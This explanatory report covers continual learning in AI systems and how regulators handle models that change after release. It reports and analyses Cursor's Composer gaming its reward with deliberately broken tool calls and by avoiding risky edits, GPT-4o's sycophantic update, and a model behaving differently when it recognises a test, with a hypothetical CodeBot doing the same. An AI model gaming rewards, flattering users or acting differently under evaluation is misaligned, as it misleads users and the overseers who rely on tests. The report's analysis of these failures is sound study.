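General-purpose frontier models (the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) do not appear to change their own parameters while people use them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a model in a chat does not change its parameters, which stay frozen after release. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues still described the current generation of models as largely static. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that providers disclose little about how often they update their models, so this evidence is not conclusive.

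People disagree about how long this will last. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought in January 2026 that continual learning in frontier models was still fairly far off, while the forum post *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that it may be closer than people assume.

One laboratory experiment has gone further than any known product. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers at six US universities gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own parameters, graded answers to practice maths problems, and a workspace without training tools. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits to itself and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original parameters, so the gains didn't build up. Three smaller versions either made no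 edit or broke themselves. The model learned from graded maths problems, not from users, and the Rio Times found no independent replication. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way, as at level 2.

The products that do change their parameters every few hours are specialised. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, write that most providers of language models train on fixed datasets or the work of paid raters and release a new model every few months. Their company, Cursor, makes a code editor and retrains its models on programmers' reactions. Trajectory sells this kind of learning as a service. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory's customers connect an openly available model to their own applications, and the platform retrains the model automatically on feedback from use. The founders say people keep control of the process.

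| Arrangement | Example | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offline retraining | Frontier chat models | Parameters | At each release |
| Rapid retraining on users' reactions | Cursor Tab | Parameters | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Rapid retraining on users' reactions | Cursor Composer | Parameters | As often as every five hours |
| Automatic retraining for one customer | Models on Trajectory's platform | Parameters | After feedback from use |
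| Stored notes | Agents with a memory service | Notes only | After a task |

### Cursor's updates every few hours

In a simplified version of the reward for Cursor Tab's code suggestions, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, then:

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

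A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15, so the best policy is to show no suggestion with less than a 25% chance. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Training then makes well-rewarded suggestions more likely. The calculation works only with suggestions from the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each updated version to collect the next batch of reactions, which is why it releases new versions so often.

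If the number of opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, the 21% drop in suggestions and the 28% rise in the acceptance rate mean that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer useless interruptions.

At this pace there is no time for the two-week quarantine that would catch a bad meter at the cooling plant. The reward also can't account for a bug that a user finds in a suggestion a month after accepting it. GitHub used reinforcement learning for a similar product but scored the suggestions with a purpose-built grader. A grader doesn't need live users, though its scores can differ from what they would want.

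In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's parameters and tests for regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version. Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether a person approves each release, which is the difference between levels 2 and 3.

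In a comparison run on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error for these small gains.

Composer also learned two ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed this because they were monitoring how often the model edited code, and they changed the reward.

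Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. This is plausible for code that doesn't run, but complaints don't help when users like the wrong behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened even though OpenAI retrains offline and has people approve each release.

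The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose training scores each reply as follows, where w is the weight given to user ratings:

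score = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user rating

An honest reply earns 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from users. A flattering one earns 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (before) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% (either change alone) | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% (both changes) | 0.68 | 0.72 |

A team that tested the two changes separately would approve both, and the combined update would favour flattery.

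OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response. The live test couldn't provide an independent check because it relied on users' approval, which had helped to cause the problem.

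The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had kept a frozen copy of that version, although freezing each release hadn't prevented the mistake.

Afterwards OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates with volunteers first, and publish the known limitations of small updates. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI announced these plans in the days after the rollback, so they aren't evidence that the new process works.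 Measuring long-term satisfaction can also miss harm, because a person may stay pleased for months with advice that harms them.

### Training on what users write next

A user's follow-up message can explain what was wrong with a reply, which a one-bit rating can't do. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) takes each user's request, the model's reply and the user's next message, and compares the original reply with what the model would have done if it had already seen that next message. Training then moves the model towards what it would have done with the message. If a user writes "I asked for three sentences", the model learns from its own ability to produce the shorter answer, so nobody has to write or grade one.

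The researchers tried this on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They report better results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following, without losses in other capabilities. Good results on standard tests may not rule out problems after release, since OpenAI's offline tests had also looked good.

A lesson from one user may be wrong for another. If someone asks for a recipe and then mentions that they're vegetarian, a model that leaves meat out of everybody's recipes has overfitted to one person, just as a system can overfit to a faulty sensor. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as a question of scope. One message can support several changes, each valid under different conditions, or provide no reliable basis for a lasting change. The paper therefore aims for selective updates that apply each change only where it is valid.

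*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) repeats the whole process. After each round of training, the provider releases the new model, collects records of its use and trains on what they contain. The paper calls this online learning, but in this report's terms it is repeated offline retraining, because training stays on the server and each version is a separate release. The paper predicts that better models will produce better records, which will in turn improve later models. The same loop would also pass on mistakes, as in the feedback loops described earlier, unless something outside it measures quality.

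### Wearing away the refusals

Providers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the same parameters hold both these refusals and the model's abilities, so a model can lose its refusals just as it can lose a skill. Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments support this, since the training weakened refusals along with other abilities. But those experiments used prepared datasets, so they don't show how quickly training on live conversations would weaken refusals.

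User ratings could make the problem worse even if the model forgets nothing. Suppose a chatbot refuses a borderline request and 100 people object, of whom 95 have a legitimate reason and five intend harm. All 100 give a thumbs-up (+1) if it then helps and a thumbs-down (−1) if it refuses again. Helping scores +1 on average whether five or fifty intend harm, because the people who would be harmed don't rate the answer.

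The provider can subtract a penalty, c, for each harmful success. Helping then scores 1 − 0.05c on average, and refusing scores better only if c is greater than 40. But the provider usually can't find out which five misused the answer. A more practical rule is to keep ratings of refusals out of training and have trained reviewers judge a sample.

### Whether evaluations expire

An evaluation describes the version of a model that was tested. Today people normally use that version until the next release, so a government institute can test a model and expect its report to remain valid for a while. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this would no longer hold with online learning. If each conversation can change the parameters, including those that make the model safe, the report gradually stops describing the model in use.

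The first steps of the argument are sound, and the previous paragraphs give some support for the last step. But a changed model isn't necessarily less safe, and how fast a report becomes outdated depends on how much the model learns. The article's "half-life" for an evaluation is a metaphor, since the article includes no measurement of one.

Its examples, also invented, concern CodeBot, a coding assistant that keeps learning for six months. In the first, CodeBot picks up exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them legitimately. In the second, users who push back gradually wear down its refusals. In the third, CodeBot learns to recognise tests and behaves more cautiously in them than with ordinary users.

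The last two have partial real-world parallels. The GPT-4o update shows that users' approval can shift a model's behaviour in a way that tests miss, though it involved flattery, not dangerous requests, and the model was frozen at each release. On recognising tests, Federico Cassano, who led research on a later version of Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulation. In his account, it tries tricks there to earn more reward, which is nearly the opposite of CodeBot's caution. Either behaviour would make the test a misleading guide to normal use.

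The article suggests four remedies and accepts that none is fully developed:

- *Limits on drift.* The model must stay within a measurable distance of the tested version, or a new evaluation follows. The difficulty is choosing the distance. The Rio Times describes another experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited just 0.016% of a small model's parameters and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. A limit on the number of changed parameters would hardly have registered that edit.
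- *Logs of what the model learned.* These help to explain a failure afterwards. With billions of tokens in each cycle, as at Cursor, nobody can read them beforehand.
- *Separate stable and adaptable parts.* Safety behaviour stays in a part that doesn't learn. This requires a different design from today's models, and the adaptable part could still steer the combined output past the stable one.
- *Continuous certification.* Regulators watch the model's behaviour as it changes. They would need constant access, and the model might learn from the tests themselves. Keeping test conversations out of the training data would reduce that risk, provided the system can identify all of them.

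Frequent testing also takes a lot of work. If an update lowers the share of harmful prompts a model refuses from 98% to 96%, the number of failures doubles, but with 580 prompts for each version the difference is only about two standard errors. At one update every five hours, a provider would need roughly 2,800 prompts a day to test this one behaviour. Software might handle that many, but experts who probe a model for help with biological weapons couldn't.

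The other promising approach in the article is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. If researchers knew which internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every update and perhaps catch the damage before behaviour changed. However, current methods describe a fixed model, and researchers lack mature ways to track the same features as a model learns. A model might also start or stop refusing through mechanisms they weren't checking.

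### Agents that learn by taking notes

An agent can learn a good deal while its parameters stay frozen. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this with 97 simulated banking tasks. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by another model, searches about 700 policy documents and changes records in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

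Each agent made four passes through the 97 tasks. The baseline agent kept nothing between attempts. A second agent was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. A third was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The two learning agents wrote their lessons as short rules for what to do in specific situations, and could search those rules in later conversations.

| Model and feedback | Average success | Tasks solved at least once |
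|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no notes | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, success or failure only | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no notes | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

With Mistral Large, the three agents started at about the same level, solving six, five and nine tasks on the first attempt. By the fourth attempt, the agent that received corrections solved 23 tasks and the one that received only verdicts solved 14, while the baseline hadn't improved. Mistral Large also did much better with the notes from Claude Sonnet 5's run than with its own, reaching 28.9%.

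Even with corrections, Mistral Large never solved 65 of the tasks. When it did solve a task, it solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% for the agent that learned from verdicts alone, presumably in part because the corrections had helped it solve harder tasks. It also misapplied some rules in situations that only resembled the original. Of the 13 tasks the baseline could solve, the agent with corrections solved 10 and the verdict-only agent solved 11, though chance could explain losses that small.

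The agent saw the correct actions before repeating each task, but Tablan and colleagues argue that it wasn't just looking up the answer, because the simulated customer varies from one conversation to the next and a second model could use the rules. That excludes simple copying, but they didn't test new kinds of task, so the result applies mainly to requests that recur. Their feedback also contained no errors, which is unlikely in a real bank, and they ran each condition only once. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory service in the experiment.

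### A permission level for notes

Setting the parameters to Level 0 would not have restricted anything in this experiment. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% without notes to 28.9% with the notes from Claude Sonnet 5's run, so an evaluation without notes would have measured a much less capable agent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative separates memory from continual learning because people can delete a bad document. This does make memory easier to repair, but both memory and continual learning can make an evaluation out of date.

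Notes therefore need their own level, as the cooling controller's did. The researchers' test software discarded notes that agents tried to write mid-conversation, and Spark's filters reject malicious or low-quality ones. No person reviewed the remaining notes in this study. This arrangement is closest to level 3, but the filters check only a note's content, and a level 3 update should also pass a test of its effect.

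In a real bank, the difference would matter if an agent refunded a fee it should have charged and the customer confirmed that the problem was solved. The agent may record a rule to refund that fee whenever a customer mentions a long-standing account. The rule would look reasonable and come from a conversation that counted as successful, and every agent that shares the memory store could then apply it. OpenAI reported a milder problem with GPT-4o, in which memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

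It makes sense to set the permission level for a note by what the note can affect. A person should approve shared rules about payments or account changes (level 2). A note of one customer's preferred language could go into a fixed field without review (level 4), since it affects only that customer. To be able to trace and remove bad rules, the operator should also save dated copies of the store and record which notes the agent read before each action. These controls will matter more if *When Memories Get Good*, a forum post, is right that written memories will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

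### Opting out of training

Consumer chat services commonly have an account setting that keeps new conversations out of training. Business contracts more often exclude the customer's data unless the customer agrees to share it. Terms vary by service and change over time, so a business should check the current terms for each product its staff use. An employee who opens a personal account at work may fall under the consumer terms.

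These settings limit which data the provider may use, but switching training off doesn't remove what existing versions have already learned. Under the terms, a thumbs-down may count as a separate submission, perhaps with the whole conversation attached. Products such as Cursor Tab also learn from whether users accept suggestions, so an exclusion that mentions only "content" could leave those reactions available for training.

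Memory is a larger gap, because writing a note isn't training. In Spark, every agent connected to the same store can use a lesson from one conversation, even when serving other users. In the banking experiment, the agent is instructed to record general patterns and leave out names and account numbers, but an instruction is weaker than a technical block. A customer who wants no lasting trace also needs control over memory and over how long the provider keeps the logs.

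An opt-out from the provider's training also doesn't apply to a company that trains its own model. Inc. Russia reports that Harvey and Rogo use Trajectory's platform to train models for contract analysis and company valuation. People whose documents pass through such a system need to ask both its operator and the maker of the original model what they learn from those documents.

Opt-outs can also skew the training data. If business customers produce 40% of a service's conversations and all of those conversations are excluded, the remaining 60% may contain far more requests for personal advice than for accounting. An update could then make the model worse at accounting while the ratings in the remaining data improve. The provider can detect this without using the excluded conversations by writing its own accounting tests or paying a few businesses for examples used only in testing.

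## What regulators and data law allow

A provider and an operator can agree on a permission level, but in some sectors the law limits their choice. The rules are most developed for medical devices in the United States. The FDA has been working since 2019 on how to regulate devices that keep learning after release, and Congress has since passed a law that covers part of the issue.

### From locked algorithms to planned changes

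The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. A significant change normally needs a new application, so a provider that wanted to retrain a model every month could have to apply each time.

In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA contrasted locked algorithms with adaptive ones, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process. The algorithms it had authorised by then were typically locked. The paper sorted changes to algorithms into three groups. Retraining a model to find more suspicious lesions in mammograms changes its performance, accepting scans from another company's scanner changes its inputs, and extending it from adults to children changes its intended use.

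The FDA warned that its proposal might need new legal powers, and Congress granted them in December 2022. A provider can now make a change without a new application if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised. The plan describes future changes and how the provider will test each one.

FDA advises on how to write a plan in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version is the August 2025 reissue. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the reissue has the same three parts and gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning.

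The advice isn't binding, and a provider can propose another approach. But if a provider departs from an authorised plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can ask a court to stop the sales or seize the product.

### The three parts of a plan

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from chest scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to the program that its maker, IMVARIA, developed under a plan.

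The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each change in enough detail to test it, and the FDA recommends keeping the list short. For example, Fibresolve's first version used only the scan. The planned change added a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out after a full breath). Version 2 combines the results of both networks.

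The modification protocol describes how the provider will collect and separate data, and how it will retrain, test and release the model. It also sets the pass marks in advance. Version 2 had to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and score no more than ten percentage points below version 1 on either measure. Both versions were tested on scans from the same 300 patients, none of whom had contributed training data.

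| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because both intervals lie well above −10. It found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease instead of 34, a small gain that could easily be chance.

The margin is also generous. With an interval this wide, version 2 could probably have passed even if its measured sensitivity had dropped by five points. The fixed minimum of 30% is useful because it would soon stop a series of such losses.

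The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their plan in the FDA's 2019 terms, which had two parts and no separate impact assessment. But their design handles missing data, the kind of risk that an assessment should find. Forced vital capacity was missing for 29 of the 300 patients, and in those cases the program falls back on version 1.

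This is a real update to an authorised device, though the evidence comes from a paper whose authors include IMVARIA staff. Version 2 was trained on the original development data, without any records from Fibresolve's use after release. The example therefore shows how a plan handles a new version, but not how well a plan controls learning from operational data.

### What the FDA asks about overfitting

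In its guidance, the FDA asks how the provider will detect and limit overfitting, and how it will stop anyone from adding malicious data. The FDA also asks what happens if developers use the same test data more than once, and whether there is a rollback plan. It leaves the answers to the provider and sets no general limit on, for example, how often a provider may reuse a test set.

It is more definite about comparisons. Providers should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against the gradual decline that statistical approval policies also try to prevent. If a change fails its test, the provider must record the failure and leave the change out. The provider may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A provider that finds such a cause after every failure gives a useless update several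 chances to pass.

The law also sets a fixed reference for comparing devices. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan for changes, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under that plan. An update that the FDA hasn't reviewed individually therefore can't become the standard for a competitor until the FDA has cleared the updated device in a new application.

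### Changes outside the plan

A plan must keep the device within its intended use. In general it should also leave the device's indications alone, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

| Device | A change its plan covers | A change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
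| Skin-lesion analysis for doctors | Two more smartphones with suitable cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Feeding-tube check on X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detection of a collapsed lung |

In the intensive-care example, the provider retrained the alarm to improve its sensitivity, then noticed that the new version could also predict trouble in advance. A learning system may well gain abilities like this by accident. The provider can't claim the new ability for the product under the existing plan, because the plan has no method for testing it.

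Even a change listed in the plan can fall outside it if the provider uses a different method. In another of the FDA's examples, the provider of software that recommends ventilator settings can't establish the correct answers as its protocol requires, so it uses another method. The change then needs a new application, as does almost any change to the plan itself.

### Automatic and site-specific updates

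The FDA uses "continuous learning" for any model change that software puts into effect automatically. This covers levels 3 to 5 on the permission scale.

The guidance says that the FDA will consider plans with automatic changes, but that such plans are more complex. It suggests that providers set boundaries for them and advises early discussion with the agency. In November 2024, an FDA official said that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI devices, Healthcare Dive reported. The plans it had authorised were for devices that stay fixed between releases.

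A plan must also specify whether every device will receive the same change or each hospital may get its own, and which local conditions justify different changes. In the ventilator example, the provider retrains the model for patients with a particular condition, checks the new recommendations against outcomes and adverse events, and installs the update only at the relevant sites.

A local model is hard to test because one hospital may treat too few patients with the condition. If a test needs 100 patients and the hospital treats 20 a year, the test would take five years. Ten similar hospitals could supply the patients in six months, but the average result could hide poor performance at one of them. The guidance also says that test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. That is sensible for a product sold everywhere, but it fits poorly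 with a model meant for one hospital.

### How many devices have a plan

Few providers use predetermined change control plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

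Use of these plans may be growing. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024. If the two counts are comparable, almost two-thirds of the 43 came in 2025.

Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. But some providers may have no significant change to plan. A provider that expects one retraining in five years may find it easier to submit one new application than to write and defend a plan.

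The public also sees only part of some plans. According to Eglovitch, 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the provider will tell users about changes. A hospital may therefore need to ask the provider what could change in a device it has bought.

Providers are unlikely to avoid review altogether. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* notes that the FDA recently rejected a petition to exempt software that helps doctors detect abnormalities in scans, and that the agency still prefers to manage later changes through predetermined change control plans.

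### When a change is substantial under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in many medical devices and AI used as a safety component in the supply of heating or electricity. The office cooling plant's controller probably wouldn't qualify, but one for a district heating network might if its failure could endanger people.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) demands a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

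- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment
- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or it alters the intended purpose

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn isn't substantial if the provider specified it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. For the heating controller, the documentation could state that learning may move one offset between 115 and 145 kW, with test results for both ends of the range. Learning within that range would need no new assessment, but retraining the whole model might.

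This resembles the FDA's plan, but it may not need a regulator's approval. For many high-risk uses outside medicine, the Act lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so nobody outside the company has to read the list of planned changes before the system goes on sale.

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial change, but the definition is hard to apply. Carvalho and colleagues go a little too far when they complain that the Act has no clear definition. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. A provider might write that the model may change in any way that keeps its accuracy above 90%. The FDA would probably find that too vague, but the Act leaves open whether it is acceptable. The Act also doesn't make clear whether an unplanned update that only improves accuracy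 "affects" compliance. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial changes.

Medical device makers may also have to judge the same update under two different tests, one in the AI Act and one in EU device law. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that device law's rules on changes contain no concept that corresponds directly to the AI Act's "substantial modification".

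### Feedback loops and input data

Article 15(4) is the EU AI Act's most direct provision on learning after release. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain.

The wording of Article 15(4) fits a bank whose high interest rates cause the defaults it predicted. It fits the earlier hospital example less well, because there accurate warnings distorted the later records. A provider that looked only for biased outputs could miss that kind of loop, so it is safer to read the article as covering any way in which outputs distort later data. The article sets no numerical test for either kind of loop.

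The operator also has a duty under Article 26(4). If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data, separately from training data, as the data from which a system produces its output. With online learning, one meter reading serves as both, so an operator that ignores a faulty meter could both breach this duty and damage the model. But meeting the duty doesn't guarantee good training data, because accurate readings from a mild month include no data from a heatwave.

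### When the operator becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an operator that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, and takes on the provider's duties, if the system remains high-risk. The original company is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must generally cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information.

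Suppose the provider of the heating controller assessed it as a frozen model, and the heating company turns on unrestricted learning. The provider did not plan for this change, and it could easily affect accuracy. The heating company would probably become the provider and need a new conformity assessment. It may not have the original test data or anyone who can test a neural network.

The case is less clear if the controller came with learning turned on and the documentation didn't mention it. The heating company only used the product as supplied, so the stronger argument is that the original provider failed to document its system. An operator can avoid most of this uncertainty by getting a written statement of the permission level that the assessment covered.

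These duties don't apply yet. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and energy supply. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

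For most systems on the market by then, the duties begin only after a significant change in design. A provider could argue that the design is the learning rule, so years of parameter changes don't alter it. A regulator might reasonably disagree if the system no longer behaves as it did before the deadline.

### Aircraft and nuclear plants

Aviation is stricter. EASA's *Concept Paper Issue 02* (2024), its guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, covers models that finish learning before approval and excludes learning in operation. The approach depends on a chain of evidence from the training data, through the learning process, to the model in the aircraft. If a parameter changes during a flight, the evidence at the end of that chain no longer describes the model in use.

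EASA began to turn this approach into formal specifications with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, and in June 2026 it proposed a third issue of the concept paper. A proposal doesn't give an aircraft maker permission to use online learning, so a maker that wants to use it would have to agree with EASA case by case on the evidence required. The maker can still record flight data, retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version as a design change.

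Nuclear regulators have published less specific advice. In their 2024 paper, the Canadian, British and American regulators warn that retraining can cause overfitting, but the paper isn't binding, and each country's existing rules still apply.

Those rules can be demanding even though they don't mention learning. In the United States, 10 CFR 50.59 lets a nuclear plant make some changes without prior approval. One condition is that the change must not more than minimally increase the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction. A plant would find this hard to show for a retrained model with a safety role unless it could quantify how likely the model is to fail. It has far more freedom with a program that has no safety role, such as one that only suggests when to repaint the car park.

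### Refusing the use of data

Approval for a learning system doesn't by itself allow the provider to use the data. In the European Union, a machine's operator and the people its data describes can each restrict that use.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers connected products, such as machines, vehicles and meters that collect data about their use or surroundings and can transmit it. Under Article 4(13), a company that holds non-personal data from such a product may use that data only if it has a contract with the product's user that allows it. In the cooling example, the operator owns the controller and the meters, so it is the user. The provider, which receives the log, is the data holder.

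If the contract lets the provider use the log only to diagnose faults, the provider may not train a model on it. The operator could also let the provider use the log to retrain the model for the operator's own building, but not the models for the other forty-nine. The contract should name these uses separately, because a phrase such as "to improve our services" could cover all of them.

This right depends on bargaining power, since a large provider may sell its controller only to customers who accept training on their data. The Data Act has rules against unfair terms that one company imposes on another, but a clause that permits training isn't automatically unfair. The Act's access rules probably don't cover the learned parameters, since they exclude information a company derives from the data through substantial further work. An operator that changes supplier can therefore take its log but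 may have to leave the trained model behind.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies when data relates to an identifiable person. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must state why it collects personal data and may not later use it for an incompatible purpose. If the building's door sensors record staff badges for security, using those records to predict how much cooling each floor needs is a new purpose. Whether it is compatible depends partly on what the staff would expect, how sensitive the data is, how the use could affect them and whether the operator removes their names. Hourly headcounts for each floor would be much easier to justify than a record of each person's movements.

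Purpose limitation binds the organisation even if nobody complains. A person who consented to training can also withdraw consent. If the organisation relies on its "legitimate interests" instead, people can object, and the organisation must stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh their interests. Even after a withdrawal or objection, the organisation can sometimes still process the data on another legal ground, such as a duty to keep medical records.

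Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful, and the model's parameters may still reflect the person's data. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A request to delete data could therefore extend to the model in some cases. This is another reason to keep a list of the records used to train each version.

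When a provider handles a hospital's data on the hospital's instructions, the hospital decides the purpose. If the provider uses the same data, such as scans, to improve its own product, it takes on full legal responsibility for that use and needs its own legal basis.

### Frontier models in California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models. It defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release.

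A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a modified model needs a new report. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, so the developer chooses its own limits, which the public can read. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a provider's limits before they apply.

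This could fail for a model that changes often, because small changes can add up unnoticed. Cursor has updated Composer as often as every five hours, a pace that would produce about 1,750 versions a year if sustained. As with the level 3 limits, it is safer to compare each new version with a fixed one, in this case the last version that had a transparency report. SB 53 doesn't require this, but a developer could commit to it in its framework.

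Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold is easy to check, but training that uses much less computation can still remove a model's refusals.

### Rules for a model that keeps changing

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that continual learning would strain all rules of this kind. Learning in use could give a model dangerous abilities that it didn't have at release, or bring back behaviour that its developer had removed. Training compute would then be a poorer guide to which models need regulation, and an audit before release would lose value as the model changed. If each user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users,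 which Wilf-Townsend writes could be "the nail in the coffin" for regulation based on models.

If the developer hosts every copy, it still controls the learning rule and can limit what that rule may change. It can test the rule on many kinds of simulated user and then inspect a sample of real copies, since it can't test a million copies one by one. The FDA similarly reviews the method and limits for site-specific updates before any local version exists. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might move "upstream" and control how developers let their models change.

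This reply is weaker for models that people run on their own computers, where the developer controls neither the learning nor the logs. It also depends on the developer being able to set meaningful limits, which is much harder for a large language model than for one coefficient in a heating controller.

Some scholars would regulate companies' practices instead of individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning causes problems for this approach too, because important changes would happen after the developer's work is done. That objection applies to rules about development, but a rule can also require a company to monitor its models after release. Close monitoring of personal copies would mean watching what people do with them, a privacy concern that Wilf-Townsend also raises.

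### Who pays for a learned mistake

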